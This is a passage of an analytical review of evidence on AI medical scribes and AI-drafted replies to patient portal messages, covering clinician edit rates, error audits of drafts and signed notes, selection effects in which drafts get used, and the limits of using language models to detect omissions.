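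### Edits based on information the scribe never had

Jeong and colleagues estimate that more than 45% of edited notes contain an ungrounded edit. They used Abridge's own data on 30,000 encounters between 2023 and 2026, in more than 50 specialties at several American institutions, and looked only at edits to the assessment and plan.

They reached the figure in two steps. A language model first compared the edits with the material the scribe had worked from, and it flagged 57% of the notes. One of the researchers then reviewed a random sample of 20 notes and judged that the model was right about 80% of them. Multiplying the two gives

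0.57 × 0.80 = 45.6%

The second number is much less certain than the first, and it depends on one person's judgment. If 16 of 20 notes are confirmed, the true share in the whole collection could plausibly be from 56% to 94%, which would put the estimate between about 32% and 54%. The share for whole notes may well be higher, because the calculation leaves out any ungrounded edits in notes the model failed to flag and in other sections.

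### Expressions of uncertainty

Doctors often hedge, writing "likely" or "possible" where a diagnosis isn't certain. Zhou and colleagues tested whether Irvine clinicians added more hedging than they removed, using a list of 536 terms. Within reworded sentences, clinicians removed 6,990 hedging terms and added 10,381. Of the 6,568 sections where such edits could shift the meaning, 3,440 became less certain overall, 2,516 became more certain and 612 stayed about the same.

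The researchers conclude that clinicians tend to make drafts less certain, but their evidence is weaker than it looks because clinicians added more hedging largely by adding more words. The clinicians' replacement text had 49% more hedging terms than the text it replaced, but it was also 43% longer on average. Hedging terms therefore rose only from about 2.9 to 3.0 per 100 words.

The list of terms also biases the result. It contains 386 terms for uncertainty and only 46 for certainty, so longer text will usually score as less certain. It includes "or" and "if", which often have nothing to do with doubt. Direct substitutions are better evidence. The most common one, changing "likely" to "possibly", reduced certainty, but clinicians made it only 71 times in 62,811 sections. Dermatologists' edits shifted the notes furthest toward uncertainty, while endocrinologists' edits shifted them toward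 certainty.

### Why clinicians edit

The reason for an edit is rarely clear from the text, so Guo and colleagues asked 30 of the Irvine clinicians, half in primary care and half in other specialties, why they made changes. Their answers fell into four groups.

| Reason | Primary care (of 15) | Other specialties (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the record accurate | 11 | 6 |
| Making the note complete and precise enough for the specialty | 12 | 13 |
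| Meeting billing, legal and evidence requirements | 12 | 13 |
| Making the note professional and quick to read | 13 | 13 |

Accuracy edits corrected misheard drug names and speakers, as well as true facts that the drafts had connected wrongly. One clinician described a draft that presented drugs they prescribe for an overactive bladder as a treatment for recurrent urinary infections, which would be inappropriate. Another found a doctor's diagnosis recorded as something the patient had said.

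Some of these mistakes come from the way conversations develop. Clinicians said that when a patient revised their story later in the visit, the draft sometimes kept the first version unless somebody restated the correction aloud. A condition mentioned in passing could also appear in the assessment as a separate diagnosis.

Specialties differed in what they considered a complete note. Rheumatologists need disease activity recorded as low, moderate or high. A clinician in psychiatry found the assessments badly lacking because the work depends on inferring what patients mean from what they say. Another subspecialist complained that the drafts sounded as if an internist had written them. Primary care doctors often added which symptoms the patient had denied, which helps the next reader see which diagnoses the doctor had considered.

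**Billing and legal requirements** lead clinicians to add details they might otherwise leave out. Before an insurer approves spine surgery, the note may have to show that the patient tried a set number of weeks of physical therapy. An oncology clinician said the billing rules for consent require far more detail than anyone would naturally say to a patient. When payment depends on visit length, clinicians also record treatments they discussed and decided against.

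Some of the hedging is for legal protection. One clinician writes "low suspicion for lupus" instead of saying the patient doesn't have it, in case the diagnosis turns out differently. Others were restoring doubt they had expressed during the visit, because the draft had turned their "possibly" into a statement of fact. The same change can therefore be a correction of the scribe's mistake, a legal precaution or a habit of style.

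Readability edits mostly made notes shorter and less like a transcript. Some clinicians also had to copy and paste the draft piece by piece because the record system stores each plan under a diagnosis.

Guo and colleagues interviewed people who had used the scribe for more than 50 visits or who promoted new technology at the hospital, so they missed clinicians who gave up on the scribe, perhaps because its notes needed too much editing.

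### Changes with experience

The best evidence on whether clinicians edit less as they get used to the software comes from the six-hospital network, and it is contradictory. Aslim and colleagues describe the acceptance rate as jumping to 80–85% as soon as physicians got the scribe and staying broadly stable afterwards. But in their analysis of experience, acceptance was 4.0 percentage points higher in months two to five than in a physician's first month, and 10.8 points higher than in the first month in months six to twelve.

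For primary care physicians, the estimated rise in acceptance was 30.5 percentage points, which is impossible if they started at 80–85%, because acceptance would exceed 100%. The baseline probably included the months before physicians had access, when the researchers recorded acceptance as zero, since the analysis has exactly as many observations as another in the same paper that covers those months. Including those zeros would inflate the estimated rise. Acceptance may have risen with experience, but the size of the increase is unknown.

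A real rise could have several causes. The company updated its software during the study. Physicians may have learned to say more aloud. Recordings did get about three minutes longer per note after six months, although the same baseline problem could affect that figure. Physicians who disliked the drafts may have stopped keeping them. Physicians may also have started checking the drafts less carefully.

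UCSF is one of the few hospitals known to be looking for such a trend. Yazdany, who directs its AI monitoring, presented work by Garcia-Agundez and colleagues that tracks edits to the history separately from edits to the assessment and plan. This is sensible because a single average could be misleading. If the software became more concise, doctors might trim less of the history while adding as much reasoning to the plan as before. The average would then fall, and it could look as though they were reviewing less. Jeong and colleagues describe Garcia-Agundez's measures, which include lexical, semantic and clinical edit distances, as coarse indicators of whether clinically meaningful edits are present.

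### What a vendor's figure leaves out

Hospitals often depend on the vendor for edit rates, as Davis did. At Davis, 87% of notes were missing from the data by accident, but other gaps result from how vendors collect and summarize the data.

Measured edit rates can depend on where doctors do their editing. In one version of Abridge's software, the physician reviews the draft in the company's own program, then sends it to the patient's record or copies sections across. In the other version, the physician does everything inside the record system. If a vendor logs only the changes made in its own program, it will miss those that doctors make after copying the text. Two hospitals using the same scribe could then get different edit rates even if their doctors edit in the same way.

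A vendor's figure also can't show whether a doctor who changed nothing read the note, and the hospital may have no other way to find out. Medical Economics (2026) reports that UCSF has no technical mechanism to confirm that a physician has read a note before signing it.

Hospitals can avoid some of these problems by keeping the drafts and final notes. At Irvine, the record system's audit trail preserved the draft and final version of each section, so Cho and colleagues could compare them directly and choose their own measures. A hospital with such an archive can calculate the edit rate by doctor and by section, and can include drafts that nobody used. If it also keeps the transcripts long enough, it can check a sample of edits to see which ones corrected the scribe and which added something new. In the six-hospital network, Abridge's transcripts and recordings stayed available for 30 days.

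## Errors in AI-drafted visit notes before and after signing

Edit logs don't show how many errors a draft contained or how many remained when the clinician signed it. Several teams have checked unsigned drafts for errors, but very few have checked signed notes, which other doctors rely on.

There is little research on ambient scribes in general. Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026) describes a review in which University of Edinburgh researchers found 27 relevant articles, only 13 of them empirical studies. They say it is still largely unknown how the risk of scribes compares with the risk of human error.

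### Errors physicians found in their drafts

During the 2024 pilot at Davis, physicians checked 356 drafts from their own visits for hallucinations, omissions, accidental inclusions, and possible bias against a group of patients. An omission was anything the physician would have included when writing without the scribe. An accidental inclusion was a real part of the conversation that the draft got wrong, for example by attributing the doctor's words to the patient. Physicians rated each problem from 0 to 5 according to the harm it could do if nobody corrected it.

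| Problem | Drafts with the problem | Drafts where physicians rated it 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Possible bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Some drafts had several problems, and 19 drafts (5.3%) had at least one that physicians rated 4 or 5, while 68% got a perfect score. Hallucinations were less common than omissions, but physicians rated 22% of them serious, compared with 11% of omissions. One of the worst drafts contained an incorrect instruction to continue the patient's current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug. Another left out a CT scan that the physician had discussed.

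The definition of an omission included findings that nobody spoke aloud, so some of the 64 drafts may have been faithful records of the conversation.

Davis also had edit rates for some notes, but Taylor and colleagues reported them separately from the error ratings, so readers can't tell from the pilot how many of the 19 dangerous drafts the physicians corrected before signing.

### An audit of three newer scribes

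Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, tested more recent software and checked the drafts against transcripts instead of physicians' memories. They ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026, and got 565 drafts. The consultations were recordings with actors, simulated American visits and scenarios written by the researchers, with no real patients involved.

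The language model Claude Opus 5 reviewed each draft 12 times, 11 times for one particular kind of mistake and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and judged 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then compared each of these with the transcript and tried to refute it, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings, from 177 drafts (31.3% of the total). Because several searches could catch the same mistake, the researchers estimate that these represent about 265 distinct errors.

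The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medication. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and the draft recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Another draft replaced ibuprofen, which the patient took for menstrual cramps, with a blood-pressure drug.

Two of the three products described physical examinations in notes on telephone consultations. Some drafts recorded plans as completed, such as a heart tracing that the patient still had to book. When one patient's name was inaudible, the draft called the patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug.

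Scribes in real clinics can often take names and dates from the patient's record, but these products didn't have that record. Excluding invented identities and dates, the share of drafts with a confirmed error falls to 24.8%.

Fox and colleagues work at Composo, a company that builds tools for evaluating AI. None of its products took part in the audit.

### Why published error rates differ

Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review 115 of the audited drafts, with 1,295 possible errors, again under a more lenient instruction. The original instruction was to reject a possible error if there was any defensible reason to do so. The lenient one was to accept anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor.

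| Reviewer | Instruction | Possible errors confirmed | Drafts with a confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model as tiebreaker | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Every row describes the same drafts, so a vendor could truthfully report that about a quarter of them contain errors or that nearly all do.

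Fox and colleagues don't treat any row as the true rate, but clinicians' judgments may be closer to the lenient reviewer's. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 confirmed errors, and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12. They also reviewed 13 possible errors that the models had rated important but rejected, and judged all 13 to be real. However, they accepted 45 of the 46 items, so they may have tended to agree with whatever the researchers showed them.

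Strictness affects the confirmation of some kinds of error more than others. Under the strict instruction, the panel of models confirmed 24.6% of possible fabrications in the full audit but only 6.1% of possible omissions. A reviewer can check whether a statement appears in the transcript, but must judge whether a missing fact belonged in the note. Omissions made up 23% of the confirmed errors, compared with between 54% and 86% in earlier audits with human reviewers. This difference is weak evidence that the newer scribes omit less.

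Reviewers also disagree about what counts as missing. Fox and colleagues examined 40 rejected omissions and found that in 10 cases the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. Some earlier researchers would have counted these as omissions because the fact was not in the section where a doctor would look for it.

A further difference is what the errors are divided by. Asgari and colleagues, whose study the audit cites, had doctors annotate notes written by language models and found hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences. That sounds much better than Davis's 11.5% of notes. But if a note has 20 sentences and errors fall independently, the chance of at least one hallucination is

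1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁰ = 26%

Real errors probably cluster, so the true figure would be lower, but it could easily exceed Davis's. Taylor Anderson's 2025 test of five scribes, reported in The Hospitalist, found an average of 3.0 errors per case that could cause moderate to severe harm. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of notes, close to Davis's 18%, but the reviewers and definitions were so different that the agreement could be a coincidence.

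Overall verdicts can conflict for similar reasons. Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, rated the notes from all six scribes they tested as good or excellent but found omissions from every one. According to the OECD's *Ontario Medical AI Scribes Found to Produce Dangerous Errors and Hallucinations* (2026), Ontario's auditor general reported that most of the province's approved scribes produced inaccurate, incomplete or fabricated notes. Both findings could describe the same software, because almost any scribe will produce notes that are good overall and still make some mistakes.

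### Scribes compared with people

Doctors who write their own notes make errors too, so an AI scribe's error rate means little without a human rate for comparison. In April 2026, researchers at the Veterans Health Administration reported one of the largest comparisons. According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), the researchers recorded five simulated primary care visits and had 11 AI scribes and 18 people write notes from the recordings. Thirty raters, who didn't know who or what had written each note, scored 10 aspects of quality.

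People scored higher than the AI scribes in all five cases. The gap was largest for a visit about acute back pain, where people averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and the AI scribes averaged 20.3, according to HealthDay (2026). Across the cases, the AI scribes scored more than one point lower on a five-point scale for thoroughness, organization and usefulness.

Difficult audio may explain part of the gap. NEJM Clinician reports that two visits included accented speech, one had background noise, and one had speakers wearing masks. The human writers also had no patient to look after, so they probably wrote better notes than they would in a busy clinic. The researchers compared finished human notes with unedited AI drafts, so the result doesn't show that signed AI-drafted notes are worse.

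A much smaller comparison favored the scribe. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, evaluators scored 18 pairs of notes, each pair from the same outpatient appointment. The scribe's notes averaged 37.1 out of 40 and the clinicians' averaged 34.6. The scribe did better on thoroughness and organization but slightly worse on accuracy, at 4.67 versus 4.83 out of 5. These clinicians had written their notes during their normal work, which may be why they did worse than the veterans' clinicians.

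Both comparisons used versions of the PDQI-9 rating scale, which reviewers may apply inconsistently. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which people rated 220 emergency department notes twice, and the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.07.

Error counts don't show conclusively whether software or physicians write more accurate notes. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025), the scribe vendor Suki had physicians and its own software write notes from recordings of 97 visits. Evaluators reported hallucinations in 31% of the software's notes and 20% of the physicians'. Physicians seem unlikely to have invented facts in a fifth of their notes, so the evaluators may have counted some reasonable inferences as hallucinations.

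In a companion paper to the audit, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) used language models to check 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections of mock consultations. Every note differed from its transcript in at least one way that mattered. The British notes averaged 10.7 such discrepancies and the American ones 7.1. Missing facts were the most common discrepancy in the British notes. These figures look far worse than the audit's 31.3% of AI drafts, but the reviewers applied a different standard, and clinicians may have left some facts out on purpose.

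### What is known about signed notes

To count retained errors, researchers need the recording, the draft and the signed note from each visit. Zhou and colleagues had all three for dictated notes in 2018. No one appears to have published an equivalent study of ambient scribes, and Fox and colleagues call such a study the obvious next step after their audit.

*For the record*, a review of AI scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites the dictation study as evidence that human review makes a meaningful difference. But transcriptionists made most of the corrections in that study, whereas doctors who use an ambient scribe usually review the draft alone. The dictation figures therefore probably overstate the effect of these doctors' review.

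Existing studies of edited notes address narrower questions. Guo and colleagues had no recordings, so they couldn't count the errors that clinicians missed. In *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, Morey and colleagues compared notes that physicians produced with Abridge's AI scribe and with human scribes across 710 emergency department visits. Quality scores were similar for adults but lower with the AI scribe for children. These scores don't measure how many errors the notes contained.

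*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) compares documents before and after editing. In simulated consultations, an AI system called g-AMIE interviewed patients and wrote notes for a physician to edit and approve. The physicians edited the notes often, but independent evaluators found no statistically significant improvement in the quality of care the notes reflected, including the suitability of the diagnoses and treatment plans. Frequent edits therefore don't necessarily make a note better. This result doesn't measure retained errors, though, and a physician who had conducted the interview would have had more to check the note against.

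Patients provide the clearest evidence that clinicians sometimes sign off on AI scribes' errors. Healthwatch, England's patient watchdog, collected 44 accounts from the public for *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026). Several patients had found mistakes that a health professional had missed. One, who worked in healthcare, found a wrong diagnosis in a summary and eventually got it corrected.

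The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* reports another English case, in which a test result read "null demyelination", meaning no damage to the insulation around the nerves. The scribe dropped "null", and the patient was told of a condition they didn't have. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes a woman who found a false claim of drug use in a medical letter.

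These cases can't be used to estimate an error rate, because the people who answered Healthwatch chose to do so and other patients may never read their notes. Patients may also be better at spotting a false diagnosis than a wrong dose. Healthwatch says it is still unclear whether AI scribes cause more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians' own note-taking.

### What clinicians report

Clinicians' reports are weaker evidence about signed notes, because a clinician who notices an error will usually fix it. At the University of California, San Francisco, physicians could comment on each draft within Abridge's software. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) analyzed 50,123 visits and found comments on 467 (0.93%). After removing comments unrelated to safety, they classified 72 of the remaining 390 (18.5%) as reports of medication errors, such as wrong doses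 or misspelled drug names.

Dai and colleagues describe the physicians' comments as signals that safety problems exist, not as a measure of how common they are. The comments therefore don't establish that about one draft in 700 had a medication error. Only 55 of the 470 physicians left any comments, and one of them left 151. A sleep specialist's complaints account for most of one category. The other 415 physicians may have seen few errors, or may have corrected them without telling anyone.

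In a randomized trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, assigned 238 physicians to Microsoft's scribe, Nabla's scribe or their usual way of working for two months. Users of the two scribes rated the frequency of clinically significant inaccuracies at an average of 2.7 and 2.8 on a five-point scale, which the researchers describe as "occasionally".

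Physicians used the scribes in roughly 15,000 visits, and the trial recorded one mild adverse event. That is somewhat reassuring about immediate harm. But a retained error might not hurt anyone until months later, and a physician who missed the error would have had no reason to report it.

British general practitioners noticed errors more often. In the *Ambient AI in primary care* survey, 45 of 141 scribe users (32%) said errors occurred often or always. Twenty of the 141 reported errors with significant to critical implications. Yet 55% of users thought the scribe's notes were better than standard ones. Both views can be reasonable if the scribe records more of the visit than the doctor would but also makes more mistakes.

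### Why missing facts are hard to find

Sorin and Klang (2026) point out in *AI Scribe Safety* that a note does not show what it omits. If a draft leaves out a patient's breathlessness, every remaining sentence may still be true, and the note may read as a complete account of an uneventful visit.

The evidence that people miss omissions more often than other errors is weaker than this argument suggests. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians caught omissions in AI-drafted patient messages at about the same rate as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. That task differs from reviewing a note of a visit the physician attended, so the result may not apply to visit notes.

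The difference is large for AI reviewers. In the companion study, Fox and colleagues made pairs of notes that were identical except for one planted flaw. The flawed note was missing a fact in 293 pairs and had something added or altered in 202. They then tested eight versions of an AI reviewer that had the transcript. The versions differed in what they were asked to check, whether they gave a verdict or a score, and how many times they answered.

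The researchers calculated how often the reviewer scored the flawed note below its accurate counterpart, counting a tie as half. Guessing would give 50%. The eight versions reached 79–94% for added or altered text but only 50–63% for omissions.

A hospital has no error-free version of a note to compare it with, so the reviewer must judge each note alone. One version of the reviewer flagged 42% of notes with an omission but also 32% of notes without one, so a doctor would learn little from its warning.

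Asking a model whether a note is missing anything gives it no particular statement to check. Fox and colleagues improved detection by having the model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. One system that did this in separate steps caught 24.6% of notes with an omission and falsely flagged 2.7% of complete ones. Another did everything in a single prompt, catching 36.9% and falsely flagging 6.2%. For omissions that could affect a patient's care or safety, the second system caught 58.9%.

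Even the better system therefore missed almost two-thirds of notes with an omission. Both systems also failed when the missing fact was mentioned elsewhere in the note. Their cutoffs didn't work on real scribes' drafts, so a hospital would have to adjust them before using them. Still, a list of facts would give a doctor something specific to check, unlike a general warning that the note might be incomplete.

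### How an error spreads after signing

The best-documented case of errors spreading downstream began with an AI summary of a hospital document rather than a scribe's note. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy London man in his mid-twenties who had gone to hospital with tonsillitis. Annie, software made by Anima Health, produced a summary that listed him as having type 2 diabetes and probable heart disease and included a list of medications. It gave the hospital's address as "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

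A staff member noticed the mistake and began to correct it but, according to a representative of the health service, got distracted and saved the original version. The man later received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening, presumably because of the false record. A nurse questioned the diagnosis at his routine blood test, and the two of them found the summary.

The reviewer had spotted the problem, but the saved document would have had an edit rate of zero, and review protects the patient only if the corrections are saved in the record.

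In the scribe cases, errors reached patients' letters and records, but the published accounts don't report whether they affected later treatment. Most discussion of those later effects is argument. Sorin and Klang describe much the same process as John Lee's "laundered history", and add that a mistake in one note could also be repeated in medication lists and billing codes. They propose tracking errors from the visit through the draft and signed note to later referrals, orders and summaries, and checking at each step whether anyone corrected them and whether they affected care.

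Errors in AI-drafted notes could plausibly spread to later notes through copying, because doctors already reuse a great deal of text. Fox and colleagues cite a study of hospital records in which 54–78% of the text in successive notes was duplicated. But that study predates ambient scribes and doesn't show how often the scribes' errors get copied.

Omissions would spread differently, since there is no false statement to copy. If the note doesn't mention the patient's breathlessness, the next doctor may assume the patient didn't have it. A later summary can be faithful to the signed note and still leave out the breathlessness.

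## AI-drafted replies to patients' messages

Patients can message their doctors through a patient portal, a secure website where they also look up test results and request prescriptions. The number of these messages more than doubled in the United States during the COVID-19 pandemic and has stayed high, according to Hu, Guo and colleagues' *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (2025). In 2023, hospitals began using language models to draft replies.

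Clinicians can ignore a drafted reply more easily than a drafted visit note, because writing the reply themselves may take only two sentences, while a note takes a page. In most deployments, they have ignored most of the drafted replies, which makes the edit rate for the rest hard to interpret.

### From message to reply

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) describes how replies are drafted in the Epic record system at the University Medical Center Groningen in the Netherlands. The language model GPT-3.5 Turbo sorts each message into one of four categories: general questions, test results, medication or paperwork. Each category has its own prompt, which gives GPT-4 the message and details from the patient's record, such as allergies, medicines and future appointments. The clinician sees GPT-4's draft next to the message and can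 start from it, start with a blank reply or leave the message unanswered. They can't send the draft without opening it first.

In one Groningen example, a patient needed to send in a stool sample after a norovirus infection. The draft said the virus can stay in the stool for up to three weeks and recommended waiting until then. The doctor instead recommended waiting four weeks, explained what further tests might follow, and wished the patient a quick recovery. The only correction to the draft's advice was the number of weeks, and most of the new words were explanation and courtesy.

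### How often clinicians use the drafts

Stanford Health Care ran one of the first pilots of AI-drafted replies, with 162 clinicians, over five weeks in the summer of 2023. According to Hu and colleagues' summary, clinicians used an average of 20% of the available drafts. They spent as long reading and writing as before, though those who answered surveys reported a lighter workload and less exhaustion. The 20% averages individual clinicians' rates, so a clinician who answered 10 messages counts as much as one who answered 200. Pooling all the replies gives about 14%.

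The table compares this pilot with later deployments. The second row is a study by English and colleagues that Hu and colleagues include in their review. The figures for UW Health in Wisconsin come from *Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers* (Afshar, Gao and colleagues, 2024), those for NYU Langone Health in New York from *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), and the later Stanford figure from *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025).

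| Deployment | What the rate covers | Use rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford, July–August 2023 | Replies with a draft available | 20% (14% pooled) |
| English and colleagues | 21,323 drafts | 12% |
| UW Health, April–December 2023 | 7,605 drafts | 17.5% |
| NYU Langone, October 2023–August 2024 | Cases where the clinician saw a draft | 19.4% |
| Groningen, March–June 2024 | 919 replies | 58% started from the draft; 25% clearly kept some of it |
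| Stanford, October 2024–January 2025 | Sample of 1,570 answered messages | 8% |

These rates don't all have the same denominator. At NYU, the software drafted an answer to every message, but 80% of the messages never received a reply. The 19.4% probably refers only to messages that clinicians answered, in which case about 4% of all the drafts became the basis for a reply.

Use of the drafts also depends on who is answering. UW Health started with 27 physicians, and the use rate rose to 35.8% after the hospital added 17 nurses and gave staff more training. At NYU, physicians preferred shorter drafts, while support staff preferred more empathetic ones.

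The Groningen rate is high partly because it counts everyone who opened the draft. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues suspected that some clinicians had clicked on the draft by mistake and then deleted it. They therefore separated the 227 replies with a BLEU-1 score (BLEU calculated on single words only) of at least 0.1 from the other 302, whose drafts they treated as largely discarded.

That cutoff may be too strict. The typical reply in the "discarded" group still had a word overlap (ROUGE-1) of 58% with its draft, compared with 16% for replies that clinicians started from scratch. BLEU can fall steeply when one text is much shorter than the other, so a reply made by cutting a long draft to one useful sentence may have been wrongly counted as discarded. The true use rate was probably between 25% and 58%.

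### How much clinicians change the drafts they use

The UW Health study is unusual in reporting edit distances from real use. Afshar and colleagues used the Damerau–Levenshtein distance, a character-level edit distance that also counts swapping two neighboring letters as one edit. They converted it to a similarity score on which 1 means identical. They put unused drafts in the same category as heavily rewritten ones, but readers can subtract the known number of unused drafts to find how many were heavily rewritten.

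| Sent reply compared with the draft | Drafts | Share of all drafts | Share of used drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 18 | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| Nearly identical (similarity of at least 0.975) | 184 | 2.4% | 13.9% |
| Similar (0.667 to 0.975) | 502 | 6.6% | 37.8% |
| Used, but less similar than that | 623 | 8.2% | 46.9% |
| Not used | 6,278 | 82.6% | |

The share of drafts with no edits was therefore 1.4%, about a tenth of the share for visit notes in the Davis pilot. Nearly half of the used drafts changed by more than a third. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* likewise found that clinicians in live pilots almost always had to edit drafts before sending them.

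In a 400-character reply, a clinician can change 10 characters, enough to insert the word "not", and the reply still counts as nearly identical.

In Groningen, the replies that clearly kept some of the draft had a median ROUGE-1 of 86%. The median is this high partly because the researchers had already removed replies that kept little of the draft, so it doesn't show that clinicians generally edited lightly. The researchers also report that clinicians "adjusted" 18% of the words in this group, but this figure measures only the difference in length between the draft and the reply. Replacing all 50 words of a draft with 50 others would count as 0% adjusted.

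A controlled study in India found far less editing. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, asked nine eye surgeons to answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery. The surgeons answered each question three ways: from scratch, by editing a GPT-4o draft, and by instructing the model to revise its draft. When they could edit the text directly, they changed only 34 of the 144 drafts and left the other 76% unedited.

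Several differences could explain the gap with Wisconsin. The Indian doctors couldn't swap the draft for a blank reply, and no real patient was waiting for the answer. The questions were also general, such as whether to rest after surgery, so a good answer didn't depend on a patient's record.

Doctors sometimes left a draft unchanged even though they didn't fully agree with it. One doctor normally tells patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but left a draft that said one week because it was "not completely wrong". Other doctors corrected clear mistakes. One draft assured patients that surgeons don't put a needle in the eye, and another told them to fast for six hours when two hours were enough.

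The light editing didn't seem to make the answers worse. Other doctors in the study, who didn't know how each answer had been written, rated the answers that started as editable drafts as more accurate, more complete and less harmful than those written from scratch. The answers written from scratch averaged 90 characters, so it was easy for the edited drafts to be more complete.

### The selection effect

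Clinicians choose which drafts to edit, and they tend to choose the better ones. The edit rate for used drafts therefore understates how much work the typical draft would need. In an invented example, software writes 100 drafts. Twenty are good and need changes to 5% of their words, while 80 are poor and need changes to 80%. Clinicians use the good drafts and discard the rest, so the hospital reports an edit rate of 5%. The average for all 100 drafts would have been

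(20 × 5% + 80 × 80%) ÷ 100 = 65%

Better software can look worse when edit rates cover only the drafts that clinicians choose to use. If an update improves 30 of the poor drafts so that they need changes to only 30% of their words, clinicians may start using those too. The average edit rate would then rise if the drafts they were already using needed fewer changes.

| | Drafts used | Edit rate of used drafts | Changes needed across all drafts |
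|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 20 | 5% | 65% |
| After the update | 50 | 20% | 50% |

The reported edit rate quadruples although no draft got worse. Reporting the use rate alongside it would keep readers from mistakenly concluding that the software had deteriorated or that clinicians had become more careful.

The effect appears in real data from Wisconsin. Clinicians made few or no changes to 15% of the drafts they used, but these were less than 3% of all the drafts.

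Chen and colleagues tested directly whether clinicians discard the worse drafts. They used a language model to check the 1,570 Stanford drafts for errors. They gave the model up to five similar messages that clinicians had already answered, as a guide to local practice. It found 36 errors in the 132 drafts that clinicians had used (0.27 per draft) and 989 in the 1,438 they had discarded (0.69 per draft).

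The exact numbers are uncertain because the model was mediocre at detecting errors. When a physician checked 100 of the drafts, the model had found 58% of the errors the physician identified, and only 44% of the errors it reported matched the physician's. But its mistakes could produce such a large difference only if they favored the used drafts, and the researchers describe nothing that would have let the model identify those drafts.

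The discarded drafts more often failed to answer the whole question, lacked empathy, addressed the patient by the wrong name or contained another patient's data, all faults that a clinician can spot at a glance. A few subtler errors were slightly more common in the used drafts, such as failing to send the patient for more urgent care or to explain what to do if symptoms got worse. Chen and colleagues had expected this pattern, but the differences were only about one percentage point or less. The used drafts contained 36 errors, so one or two cases could account for each difference.

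If the pattern is real, discarding drafts is a form of review that removes obvious errors but isn't counted in edit rates. The errors left in the drafts clinicians edit would then be hard to see, which is consistent with a simulation in which physicians sent erroneous replies.

A low use rate is weak evidence that the drafts are bad, because clinicians also discard drafts for reasons unrelated to quality. In Groningen, every specialty used the same prompts, but orthopedic clinicians started from the draft in all 27 of their replies and oncology clinicians in 15 of 70. When UW Health improved its prompt, the share of drafts that physicians marked with a thumbs-down fell from 12.0% to 8.2%, but the use rate also fell, from 20% to 15%. Afshar and colleagues suggest that physicians had already made up their minds about the drafts.

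### Time spent reading and writing

NYU reported one of the few time savings in real use. Clinicians who started from a draft took a median of 331 seconds to respond, about 7% less than the 355 seconds for those who wrote from scratch. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* adds that the time spent reviewing, editing or ignoring drafts often offset this gain. The drafts may not have caused the difference, because clinicians probably chose them for messages that were easier to answer.

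In Groningen, the median total time was almost the same, at 153 seconds for replies that kept some of the draft and 157 seconds for replies written from scratch. Clinicians who kept some of the draft spent 14 seconds less writing but took 19 seconds longer to start. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* also found that physicians at the University of California, San Diego, who had access to drafts spent longer reading and no less time replying.

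That extra reading time will disappoint anyone hoping to save time, but it is some evidence that clinicians read the drafts before using them, which an edit rate can't show.

A draft may not save time if the doctor edits it. In the Indian study, doctors averaged 28 seconds per question with an editable draft and 52 seconds without one, but they averaged 50 seconds when they edited the draft.

### Dartmouth's estimate of editing load

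Researchers at Dartmouth wanted to know how much editing drafts would need without waiting for a hospital to use them. For *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, which they presented at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, they compared drafts with replies that clinicians had written without seeing them. The comparison has three steps:

1. A program splits the clinician's reply into sentences.
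2. For each sentence, a trained language model looks for a passage in the draft that the clinician wouldn't need to rewrite. If it finds one, the sentence is a match. Otherwise, it counts as an expected addition.
3. The program removes the matching passages from the draft and counts each remaining sentence as an expected deletion.

The score is then

2 × matches ÷ (2 × matches + additions + deletions)

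Suppose the clinician's reply has five sentences and the draft has eight, two of which match. The clinician would have to add three sentences and delete six, so the score is 4 ÷ 13, or 31%.

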